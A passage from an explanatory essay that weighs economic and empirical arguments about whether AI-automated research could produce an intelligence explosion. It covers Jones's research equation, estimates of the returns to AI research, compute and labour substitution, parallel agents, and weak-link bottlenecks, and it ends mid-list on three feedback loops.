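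Loosemore and Goertzel responded to a list of possible bottlenecks that Sandberg had posted online. They argued that a working human-level AI would attract so much money that economic growth and investment would stop being limits. If the software proved too complex to improve, the AI could still run on faster hardware. Communication delays inside the machine would not matter much at first, because signals travel far more slowly in the brain than in electronics. If the first system needed a supercomputer, there could be few copies at first, but this limit would ease as hardware became cheaper.

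Their main argument about slow experiments is that research laboratories complain about the cost and shortage of good scientists, not about the speed of nature. They say it would be a strange coincidence if science had reached the limits of its supply of scientists and of experimental speed at the same time. More scientists would probably discover faster ways to experiment.

This is less of a coincidence than it sounds, because a sensible laboratory spends money on scientists or equipment depending on which would help more. Over time, both should limit its work to a similar extent. The argument gives some reason to expect that better scientists would speed up experiments, but no estimate of how much, and Loosemore and Goertzel acknowledge that they have no solid basis for saying where the limits are.

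They also argue only for AI between 100 and 1,000 times human level, a modest claim compared with an asymptote, and think no analysis could yet reach sensible conclusions about a millionfold increase. A thousandfold increase takes only about ten doublings, but Thorstad still considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, since rapid growth often stops much sooner. His demand for evidence applies more strongly to unlimited hyperbolic growth, which would also have to overcome every later bottleneck.

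### Which disagreements a measurement could settle

Chollet also argued that intelligence cannot grow independently of a body, an environment and a culture. He suggested that a human brain might not survive long in an octopus's body, and pointed out that children who grow up without human contact do not develop normal human abilities. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems.

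Yudkowsky replies to the theorem that most of those possible problems have no patterns, whereas the real world has many. Suppose a coin has landed heads 150 times and tails 75 times. A simple learning rule gives heads a probability of about two-thirds on the next flip, and adapts if another coin behaves differently. The rule can't beat guessing on a fair coin, but it works for many biased coins even when the bias isn't known in advance. Human intelligence is more general than an octopus's in the same practical sense, and people have walked on the Moon although their ancestors evolved on the savanna.

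Chalmers replies that if intelligence needs a body and a culture, designers can give AI a robotic body or a simulated environment, and other intelligent systems to interact with. This answers the claim that an explosion is impossible in principle, but leaves open how much experience an AI would need and how long it would take to get it. Yudkowsky points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed human Go players after three days of playing against itself. But Go has fixed rules and an exact score, so a computer can generate practice games far faster than most real experiments can run.

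These disputes are therefore partly about definitions and partly about speed. Whether a person and an octopus share general intelligence depends on what we mean by the term. Chollet's claim that civilisation is already a self-improving system likewise depends on what we mean by "self-improving", and Yudkowsky accepts it if any positive feedback loop counts. We could agree on both definitions and still not know how quickly AI would improve.

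Chalmers avoids much of the argument over how to define intelligence by considering any ability that helps a system create successors with more of that ability, such as programming. If gains in programming ability lead to proportional gains in the ability to build better programmers, programming ability can explode even if general intelligence does not exist. Whether scientific ability or wisdom would rise with it depends on how these abilities are related.

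In AI research, people can test whether further gains get easier or harder. Suppose AI software becomes twice as efficient, so that the same chips can do twice as much research. The next doubling of efficiency will take less time than the last one if it needs less than twice as much research, and more time if it needs more than twice as much, even though the AI doing the research has improved.

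## Estimates of the returns to AI research

Growth economists have an equation for weighing the extra research AI can do as it improves against the growing difficulty of further improvements. Since 2024, several researchers have tried to estimate its constants for AI. Their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for an asymptote, largely because the researchers count different things as research and as progress.

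### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones devised the equation to describe how researchers raise the technology of a whole economy:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In models of AI, A usually stands for software efficiency, the amount of AI work of a given quality that one unit of computing power (compute) yields. L is research effort, which we can think of as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the pace of progress.

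The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is ½, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

The exponent β measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easiest to see if we divide both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

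(dA/dt)/A = δL^λ A^(−β)

If β is 0, a team of constant size keeps improving software by the same percentage every year. If β is ½, the growth rate of software falls by about 29% each time A doubles. If β is 1, the growth rate halves with each doubling, so A grows linearly.

The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, is called the returns to research. For software efficiency to keep growing at a steady rate, L^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so each doubling of A requires 2^(1/r) times as much research effort as the one before. Effort must rise by 41% per doubling if r = 2, by 100% if r = 1, and by 300% if r = ½. Equivalently, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles.

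### What happens when AI does the research

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of compute, C. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the power law, with a feedback exponent p = 1 + λ − β. It has a vertical asymptote if p is above 1, which happens exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency supplies twice as much research effort, while the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort to take the same time. If r is above 1, research effort grows faster than required, so progress speeds up.

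The table shows one case below the threshold, one at it, and one above it. In all three, λ is 0.6 and software efficiency initially grows at a rate that would double it about every four months. The entries are multiples of the starting efficiency.

| Years since full automation | r = 0.75 (β = 0.8, p = 0.8) | r = 1 (β = 0.6, p = 1) | r = 1.5 (β = 0.4, p = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
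| 2 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 2.4 | 29 | 122 | 9.8 million |
| 2.5 | 32 | 148 | no value |
| 5 | 243 | 22,026 | no value |

World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the case below the threshold as growth that decays towards zero. This is true of the percentage growth rate, but with r = 0.75, software still becomes 243 times as efficient within five years.

Full automation could also speed up research whatever the value of r. Daniel Eth and Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that soon after AI can do all the research, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. The pace of progress would jump at once, and r would determine only whether it then kept rising or started to fall.

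r also doesn't determine how quickly an asymptote arrives, because that depends on the difference between λ and β rather than their ratio. If λ were 0.3 and β were 0.2, r would still be 1.5, but p would be 1.1 and the asymptote would be five years away instead of two and a half.

The threshold of 1 also depends on the assumption that L = CA. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated the returns to AI research for Epoch AI, an organisation that measures trends in AI, use a more general version in which the number of AI researchers is proportional to A^c. The constant c would be below 1 if, for example, some improvements made models cheaper to train without making them equally cheaper to run. An asymptote then requires r to be above 1/c. If c is 0.8, r has to be above 1.25, a significant difference because most estimates of r are close to 1.

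Other feedback loops could lower the threshold. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, models a network of sectors in which research and automation in one make research in the others more productive, and derives a condition for super-exponential growth. For example, suppose AI researchers work on both software and chips, and an improvement in either lets proportionally more of them run. Growth then has an asymptote if the returns in the two fields add up to more than 1, even if neither return exceeds 1 on its own.

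### Moore's law

The economists Nick Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found the 18-fold rise in the research needed to keep Moore's law going, which Thorstad cites against an intelligence explosion. According to EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, they found a similar pattern in many other industries and concluded that "ideas, and the exponential growth they imply, are getting harder to find".

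Sceptics about AI often cite this result. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), for instance, includes it in an argument that bottlenecks will limit how far AI can go. But the result shows only that β is above 0. To find r, we have to compare the growth in research with the growth in what it produced.

Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled between 21 and 22 times. Research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. So r was about 5, and each doubling of transistors took only about 14% more research than the one before. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research, an r of 5 would have been far more than enough for an asymptote.

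A chip with twice as many transistors did not do the work of twice as many engineers, and there is no reason to expect AI software to have the same returns as chip manufacturing. The example shows only that ideas can get much harder to find while r stays well above 1.

### Estimates from papers, staff and computing power

If research effort and software efficiency have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. This ratio is hard to estimate because nobody has a good record of either quantity.

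Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho made estimates of this kind in 2024, using the number of papers published in a field as a proxy for research effort. Ho and Whitfill later extended the approach to language models. They combined yearly paper counts from OpenAlex, a public index of research, with estimates of software progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Their central estimates of r were above 1 in all three fields, and highest in language models, but they considered the uncertainty large enough that r could be on either side of that threshold.

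Eth and Davidson compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of human researchers. For efficiency, they collected estimates from several fields:

- The computing power needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019.
- For language translation, it halved every four to six months. For the game of Go it halved every four months, and for the video game Dota every 25 days, though these estimates are rougher and cover shorter periods.
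- For large language models, Epoch AI estimated that it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of five to fourteen months.
- The cost of running a language model of fixed ability halved about every 3.6 months from November 2021, partly because hardware got cheaper and profit margins fell.

Forethought gives most weight to language models, which seem the most likely basis for automated researchers. The eight-month figure probably understates progress because it leaves out improvements made after the initial training, while the cost figure probably overstates it. Eth and Davidson therefore estimated that efficiency doubles about every six months, both for training and for running models. They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than the research effort behind it, which means r is probably above 1.

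In Davidson's work on retraining, p is about 1.2, which suggests a gap of about 0.2 between λ and β. That would make r 1.25 if λ is 1 and about 1.7 if λ is ½.

Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort using OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. AI companies probably spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute, so Ho and Whitfill gave compute growth two-thirds of the weight. On this measure, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year while software efficiency grew about threefold, which gives an r of about 0.96.

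An estimate this close to 1 could easily fall on the other side of it. The next table shows how the estimate changes if we keep the OpenAI figures for research effort but change the doubling time of software efficiency, or if we count only staff.

| Doubling time of software efficiency | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and compute |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months (slow end of Epoch AI's interval) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
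| 8 months (Epoch AI's central estimate) | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 6 months (Forethought's estimate) | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 months (fast end of Epoch AI's interval) | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The choice of input matters because companies have increased their computing power faster than their staff. If research effort is measured only by the number of people, a modest increase in effort appears to have produced a large improvement in software. But if experiments on large clusters were responsible for most of that improvement, effort grew much more, and r is lower.

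The uncertainty about software progress matters even more, since the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of almost three. By comparison, the share of spending that goes to compute hardly matters. Ho and Whitfill guessed that it was between 59% and 75%, and their estimate of r stays between 0.93 and 0.99 throughout that range.

### Errors in the records

Counting language papers or OpenAI's staff misses relevant research done elsewhere. For example, most large language models use residual connections, which let information skip past a layer of the network, and that idea owes a lot to computer vision research. The staff count also leaves out universities. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than the leading companies, so including it would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise r. But they also think ideas from outside the companies may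 be less useful, because many may not work at the scale of the largest models.

The record of software progress has a different weakness. Researchers have only an average growth rate over several years, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume the rate was constant. They call the evidence for this assumption weak, and suggest that progress may have accelerated with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

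Even a slight acceleration in software progress would change the conclusion. If λ is 1 and software's growth rate was rising by 5% a year, the OpenAI figures give an r of almost exactly 1 instead of 0.96. If the growth rate was rising by 20% a year, r is about 1.16. The estimates of software progress are much too rough to reveal an acceleration of 5% a year.

These errors do not obviously cancel, and they are large relative to the gap between the estimates and the threshold. The evidence up to 2025 therefore supports a fairly wide range for r, perhaps from 0.5 to 2. A software-driven explosion is plausible on this evidence, but has not been shown to be more likely than not.

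### The sceptical estimates of 2026

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas were more pessimistic in November 2026. According to Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they showed that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has cost more in research spending than the last. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

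Under Jones's equation, each unit of progress becomes more expensive whenever β is well above 0, so rising costs alone don't show that r is below 1. Moore's law also became more expensive to maintain, with an r of about 5. Measuring research effort by spending also tends to give lower returns than counting researchers would, because spending includes compute, which has grown faster than staff. Spending may be the right measure if money for compute is what limits research, but it is less suitable for estimating what would happen if the supply of researchers grew enormously while the chips stayed the same.

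Naam calculated in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". If the threshold is 1, his estimate puts the loop's present strength between 0.1 and 0.2, well below anything in the table above. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, that he could be doing the same, and that the subject needs better data.

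Naam's figure is low partly because he finds that extra AI activity produces surprisingly little useful work. OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. At that rate, doubling the tokens increases the number of experiments by about 7%. Naam also cites a report from Anthropic that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace of progress, which suggests that much of AI's help has gone into keeping up with harder problems.

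The comparison between tokens and experiments is a poor measure of r. Experiments may have become larger or better designed, and researchers also use tokens to write software, read papers and analyse results. If a company has a fixed number of chips for experiments, extra tokens cannot increase the number of experiments much, however useful the tokens are. People also still directed the work, and when people are the slowest part of the process, the value of extra AI labour can be low until AI can replace them, and then rise sharply.

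Naam could rightly reply that full automation will not remove diminishing returns. This is a reason to expect β to be above 0, but it is not evidence that r is as low as 0.1. A sound estimate for full automation would need to distinguish limits caused by people from limits that would remain without them.

### How much parallel agents add

All these models depend on how much research speeds up when a company runs more AI researchers at once. In an illustrative model by Eth and Davidson, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, so λ is 1. Naam reports that a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assumes a larger effect. In their model, doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, so λ is about 1.4.

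Such differences grow quickly with the size of the workforce. If a company runs 1,024 times as many researchers, progress speeds up about 16,000-fold when λ is 1.4, 1,024-fold when λ is 1, 32-fold when λ is ½, and twofold when λ is 0.1.

In a second article, Naam argued that experiments with teams of AI agents point to the bottom of this range or below it. He distinguished speed from intelligence. Many agents can finish a divisible task sooner than one can, but their ability to solve *harder* problems rises very slowly with their number and may stop rising. In his view, the clearest evidence from larger teams shows logarithmic returns or worse. Under logarithmic returns, going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 brings the same gain as going from 100 to 1,000.

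Truly logarithmic returns would rule out an asymptote in Jones's framework. If we replace L^λ with log L and let AI do the research, software's growth rate is proportional to log(CA) × A^(−β). For any β above 0, this rate eventually falls towards zero. If β is 0, A follows the law A log A, so it grows faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity in finite time.

If r is above 1, a low but constant λ delays the asymptote but doesn't remove it. Estimates of r come from the ratio of two growth rates, so if the true λ is smaller than people think, β must be smaller by the same proportion. Suppose r is 1.2. With λ at 0.6, β is 0.5 and p is 1.1. With λ at 0.1, β is about 0.083 and p is about 1.017, and the asymptote takes six times as long to reach from the same initial growth rate.

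Naam's evidence counts more strongly against an asymptote if adding copies of an AI model speeds up research less than adding human researchers does. The estimates of β come from a period when people did almost all of the research. If λ was 0.6 for people and β was 0.5, but λ is only 0.1 for AI copies, p falls to 0.6 and there is no asymptote. A lower λ for AI copies is quite possible, because a thousand copies of one model are likely to try similar ideas and make similar mistakes, while a thousand people have different training and interests.

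It is much less clear that these experiments measure the right λ. When many agents attack one hard problem, most of their attempts may be redundant, but researchers in a field can divide its many problems among themselves. Naam accepts that independent jobs can show linear returns, so the right λ depends on how much of AI research consists of such jobs.

The experiments also hold the intelligence of each agent fixed, whereas AI research aims to raise it. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably achieve little, yet in most models of an intelligence explosion, AI researchers become more numerous rather than more intelligent. If greater intelligence helps research more than greater numbers, the effective value of r is higher than in these models. But if we measure progress by intelligence instead of efficiency, progress has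 probably been slower, which lowers r. Nobody has good data on the size of either effect.

Around 10,000 OpenAI agents worked simultaneously for 88 hours on a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. This might seem to count against Naam, who replies that the result doesn't show how much the additional agents contributed. Measuring that would require repeating the attempt with 100 agents and with 1,000.

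### Low-hanging fruit

Researchers at METR have suggested a reason why agents can make impressive discoveries and still add up badly. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can eventually reach all of them, but an agent can reach only those below a certain height. If x is the effort that people put in, y is the effort of agents, and h is the share of apples that agents can reach, then

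apples remaining = h·e^(−ax−by) + (1−h)·e^(−ax)

where a and b measure how quickly people and agents find apples. Agents are cheap and fast, so b can be much larger than a. But y appears only in the first term. If h is 0.4 and agents work alone, they can pick 40% of the apples very quickly, and after that no amount of extra effort or extra copies will get them any more. Progress resumes when people do more work or when a better model arrives with a larger h.

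Cunningham and Shetty estimate that, as of March 2026, agents' improvements to a well-studied algorithm were worth between a week and a month of professional work. They stress that running an agent twice will not produce twice as much value.

Their evidence includes a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had an agent work for about two days on training a small language model. About 20 of the roughly 700 changes it tried helped, and together they cut training time by roughly 11%. Karpathy confirmed that the improvements were real and that he had not found them himself, but they were mostly adjustments to existing settings. In a public competition to train a similar model as fast as possible, entrants had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One of the deeper human contributions was Muon, a new method for updating the model during training, which saved 21% and has since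 spread to much larger models. Two contributions made with AI saved about 1.2% and 0.9%.

This seems to describe AI research in early 2026 better than a model that treats every agent as a fraction of a human researcher. It also casts doubt on using a single value of r. In Jones's equation, past discoveries affect future research only through A, so two equally efficient algorithms have equal room for improvement. In the apple-picking model, agents can improve an algorithm much less if agents have already worked on it than if only people have, even when the two algorithms are equally efficient. Returns measured on algorithms that only people have worked on would therefore overstate what agents can achieve once agents have done most of the work.

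An intelligence explosion is possible in the model. Cunningham and Shetty derive a condition for one that is much like r > 1. If we measure agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, each doubling of that length must enable them to improve the next generation by more than one doubling. Whether this happens depends on how many improvements are just beyond the agents' current abilities.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research has plenty of easy results left to find. In a passage that Smith quotes, he argues that it resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI already excels, where great persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields uncover many such results. AI has overtaken the best people within a few years in areas where it can practise thousands of times and check its answers, and Patel believes AI research is another such area.

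He is probably right about parts of it. An agent can test a faster piece of code or a new prompt within minutes. The comparison is weaker for pretraining, which Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to find harder to improve because it takes a long and expensive run to learn whether a change works at full scale. So the returns to research may well differ from one part of AI development to another, with the highest returns where changes are quickest to test.

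### What experiments could measure

Ho and Whitfill concluded that experiments are now the best way to make progress. They expected little from further statistical work on the existing records, because the data are rough and Jones's equation is being used far outside the conditions for which he designed it. He designed it for national economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but in a software intelligence explosion research effort could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years.

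The equation puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it gives the absurd result that an unlimited number of them would make unlimited progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, one of the inventors of the GPT models, could not do this in five minutes. The copies would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

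The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software, A, limits how much extra researchers can add. If the fastest possible progress is proportional to A, software can grow no faster than exponentially, whatever the value of λ/β. An asymptote would require the limit to rise more than proportionally with A. This modification makes the model more realistic but harder to estimate, because existing data come from a period when research was far from such a limit.

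Experiments could test several of these assumptions separately. Researchers could measure how much software progress comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. If most of it comes from data, AI that only invents algorithms will contribute less. Researchers could also test how often an improvement that works in a small training run works in a large one. If small runs reliably predict the results of large ones, AI researchers can try many ideas with little compute. Otherwise, each serious test will need a share of the company's largest cluster.

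Testing whether an innovation works at the scale of the largest models requires training a model at that scale, which few organisations can afford. Ho and Whitfill therefore do not expect experiments to settle the matter completely. Even an exact measurement of r at one point in time could not establish an asymptote, because r would have to stay above 1 through every later doubling.

The estimates of r above 1 imply an explosion on fixed hardware only if extra AI researchers can make progress without extra compute for their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this assumption. In Ho and Whitfill's simplest calculation, two-thirds of the effect of research effort comes from compute. Holding compute fixed then cuts the effective r to a third, from 0.96 to about 0.3, and all their central estimates fall below 1. The most valuable experiment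 may be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and see how much each team discovers.

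## Compute, unautomated tasks and reinvested income

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas about AI. Suppose a company replaces 1,000 human researchers with a million equally able AI researchers but keeps the same chips for experiments. Each AI then has a thousandth of the compute that each person had. If most ideas fail, and only experiments can show which ones work, the million AIs may discover little more than the 1,000 people did.

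They would at least look for ways to use less compute. They could choose experiments more carefully, design small ones that answer the same question as a large one, and rewrite code to run more efficiently on the chips. AlphaEvolve, an AI agent built by Google DeepMind, has found improvements that cut the time needed to train language models by 1%. Whether software can improve explosively on fixed hardware depends on how far such savings can go.

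### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. The usual way to build it into a model is the constant-elasticity production function. If K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, effective research effort F is

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, this formula would divide by zero, and economists use F = K^γ L^(1−γ) instead. Doubling both inputs always doubles F. The value of σ matters only when one input grows faster than the other.

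The table shows what happens when labour grows and compute stays the same. Compute, labour and research effort all start at 1, and γ is ½.

| σ | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with 1,000,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 266 | 250,500 | none |

When σ is 0.5, the power (σ−1)/σ is −1, so a thousandfold rise in labour gives F = 1/(½ + ½/1,000), or just under 2. The labour term has almost vanished, but the compute term stays at ½ however much labour is added, so F stays below 2. When σ is 2, the power is ½ and F = (½ + ½√1,000)², which is 266. The labour term now keeps growing as labour is added, and the compute term hardly matters.

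Any σ below 1 limits what labour can achieve alone, but the limit may be very high. With γ at ½, the limit is 16-fold when σ is 0.8, 512-fold when σ is 0.9 and over 500,000-fold when σ is 0.95. So a compute bottleneck could rule out an asymptote and still let research speed up several hundredfold.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu worked out what this means for a software-driven explosion in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They put F into Jones's equation in place of the number of researchers, and assumed that AI does the research and that better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. In terms of the returns to research r, which is λ/β, software efficiency has an asymptote in these cases:

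- If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1, the same threshold as if experiments needed no compute at all.
- If σ is exactly 1, r has to be above 1/(1−γ). When compute has two-thirds of the weight, that means above 3.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because it would allow a constant number of human researchers to produce an explosion without AI. With σ below 1 and a more ordinary β of ½, research effort soon approaches its limit, and software efficiency eventually grows roughly with the square of time.

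### Evidence from four AI companies

When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that wants the most research for its money buys more compute per employee, and σ determines how much more. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If σ is 0.5, the company buys about three times as much compute per employee, and compute's share of its budget falls. If σ is 2, it buys a hundred times as much, and the share rises. Whitfill and Wu used this relationship to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

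They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Staff numbers came from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees. They took wages from company accounts where they could, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. They based the price of compute on rental prices for the chips each company was probably using. They had almost no data on research compute, so they took the ratio from a press report that OpenAI's research compute had cost a third as much as its training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year.

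In the baseline version, σ was 2.58. Compute had become far cheaper relative to staff, and the companies had responded by spending a larger share of their budgets on it, as they would if it could replace staff. On this estimate, compute is not a serious bottleneck, and software could have an asymptote if r is above 1.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced the raw amount of compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, meaning experiments about as large as its main training runs. They did so because a laboratory that trains huge models may learn little from the small experiments that were informative in 2016. Training runs had grown so fast that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to staff, even though compute itself was getting cheaper. The companies still spent a rising share of their money on experiments, as they would if staff could not replace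 them. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Measurement error in the data is unlikely to explain the gap. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for their uncertainty about the figures, the standard errors were 0.66 and 0.42, so each estimate would stay on the same side of 1 even if it were off by two standard errors. The estimates differ because they use different inputs. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed σ enormously, which is evidence against the baseline version, because σ should not have changed if raw compute were the right input.

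The other version has a worse data problem, because if research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments is the same for every company in every year. The estimate therefore reflects only how companies' staff grew, not how they changed the number of experiments when the price changed. Whitfill and Wu say this version "could be badly wrong" if the ratio varied a lot. Both versions also assume that companies could buy their preferred mix of chips and people at market prices. But in an industry growing this fast, a company may buy every chip it can get because investors have just supplied the money, or hire slowly because new staff take time to train.

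These results are too fragile to establish whether σ is above or below 1. The conditions for an asymptote also depend on whether AI researchers get better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Testing every idea at a fixed fraction of full scale, such as a thousandth, does not change those conditions. But if predictions kept improving, so that the number of useful experiments on the same chips rose in proportion to software efficiency, both inputs would grow together, and the threshold would again be an r above 1, even if σ were zero.

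### Tasks that AI cannot do

People are also a scarce input as long as some of their work can't be automated. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, linked this problem to the economist William Baumol's "cost disease". A string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to play as it did two centuries ago, while factories make goods with less and less labour, so concerts become more expensive relative to goods. As the activities that improve fastest become cheap, spending shifts towards those that don't improve. Aghion and colleagues inferred that growth may depend less on what we are good at than on what is essential and hard to improve.

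Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applied this reasoning to research. He treats a project as a large set of tasks, some done by people and others by machines, and combines the tasks with a constant-elasticity function. His main examples correspond to a σ of 0.5, with machines accounting for a third of research spending. In that case, if machines became infinitely good at every task they already do, research would speed up by a factor of only 2.25.

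That gain is the product of two equal factors. Machine tasks no longer slow research down, which makes it 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also move the third of its budget that it spent on machines to human tasks, which makes research 1.5 times as fast again. If AI does half of the machine tasks and equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators does the rest, infinitely capable AI speeds up research by only 44%.

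Automating more of the tasks humans do has a much larger effect than making machines better at the tasks they already do. In the following table, AI is infinitely good at every task it does, and the other assumptions are unchanged.

| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |
| 99% | 22,500 |
| 100% | no limit |

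Jones considers a field transformed by AI if it accelerates tenfold. Under these assumptions, AI would have to take over about half of the tasks humans now do to meet that test, however intelligent it was. If it took over 80% of them, it would need to be only about ten times as productive at them as today's machines are at the tasks they already do.

The maximum speed-up in the table is proportional to 1/h², where h is the share of today's human tasks that people still do. If AI takes over a tenth of the remaining human tasks every year, the maximum speed rises by about 23% a year, which is exponential growth. It becomes infinite only when h reaches zero. So with bottlenecks of this strength and a fixed number of people, research can have a vertical asymptote only if AI takes over the last human task by some definite date and no other slow input remains after that.

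The argument for a σ as low as 0.5 rests partly on a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated how team members' contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and found σ below 1 in all of them and close to 0.5 in the typical field. Jones, an economist, also notes that a computer takes a minute to do a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists have not come to understand the economy millions of times faster.

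The 2019 study measured how well researchers can make up for each other's weaknesses, which may differ from how well AI can make up for a lack of people or compute. The computer example is more persuasive because it concerns machines, but a calculator can't choose what to calculate, so it is a poor guide to AI that can. Jones thinks the answer varies by field. He accepts that superintelligent machines could apparently speed up progress enormously in fields where nearly every task is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design. AI research lies somewhere between software design and the laboratory sciences, depending on how much of it consists of large experiments.

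### Weak links in the whole economy

Bottlenecks can appear again when research results reach the economy. Benjamin Jones expects that even if AI sped up progress tenfold in some fields, the fields that stayed slow would hold down overall growth. Software, for example, makes up about 2% of American output. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5 and nothing else changes, an infinite supply of software would make the country only about 2% richer.

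In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Charles Jones, who devised the equation for research, and Christopher Tonetti call such bottlenecks weak links and use the history of automation to estimate their effect. They found that, within individual tasks, machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. A three-point gap doubles a machine's relative advantage about every 23 years. The benefits of automation therefore come mainly over the long run, as tasks move from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of Jones and Tonetti's talk at Princeton, automation accounts for around half of past economic growth.

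Their simulations of the future vary widely. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes results in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion may become detectable after 2100. In the fastest scenario, where AI brings progress like Moore's law to every task, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). At that rate the economy would double in less than six years. The blogger expects growth of at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider.

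Both the slow scenarios and the fast one include weak links, so weak links alone can't explain slow growth. Growth also depends on how quickly machines improve and take over more tasks. In a related paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. Someone who expects AI to do nearly all work by 2035 could accept that argument and still predict an explosion.

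### When compute grows too

Whitfill and Wu held compute fixed because they wanted to know what would happen soon after full automation, but compute grows over a longer period. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review.

If compute kept doubling at that pace and AI labour grew even faster, research effort would keep growing even with σ below 1, eventually at the same rate as compute. Under Jones's equation, software efficiency would then grow r times as fast as compute, so with an r of 1 it would also double every seven months. This would be rapid exponential growth with no asymptote. For an asymptote to occur with σ below 1, the growth rate of compute would have to rise as AI improved.

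Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill described how this could happen in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. AI can improve itself through three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, which make better use of existing chips.
- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research now done by companies that design chips and the machines for making them, so that each new chip does more.
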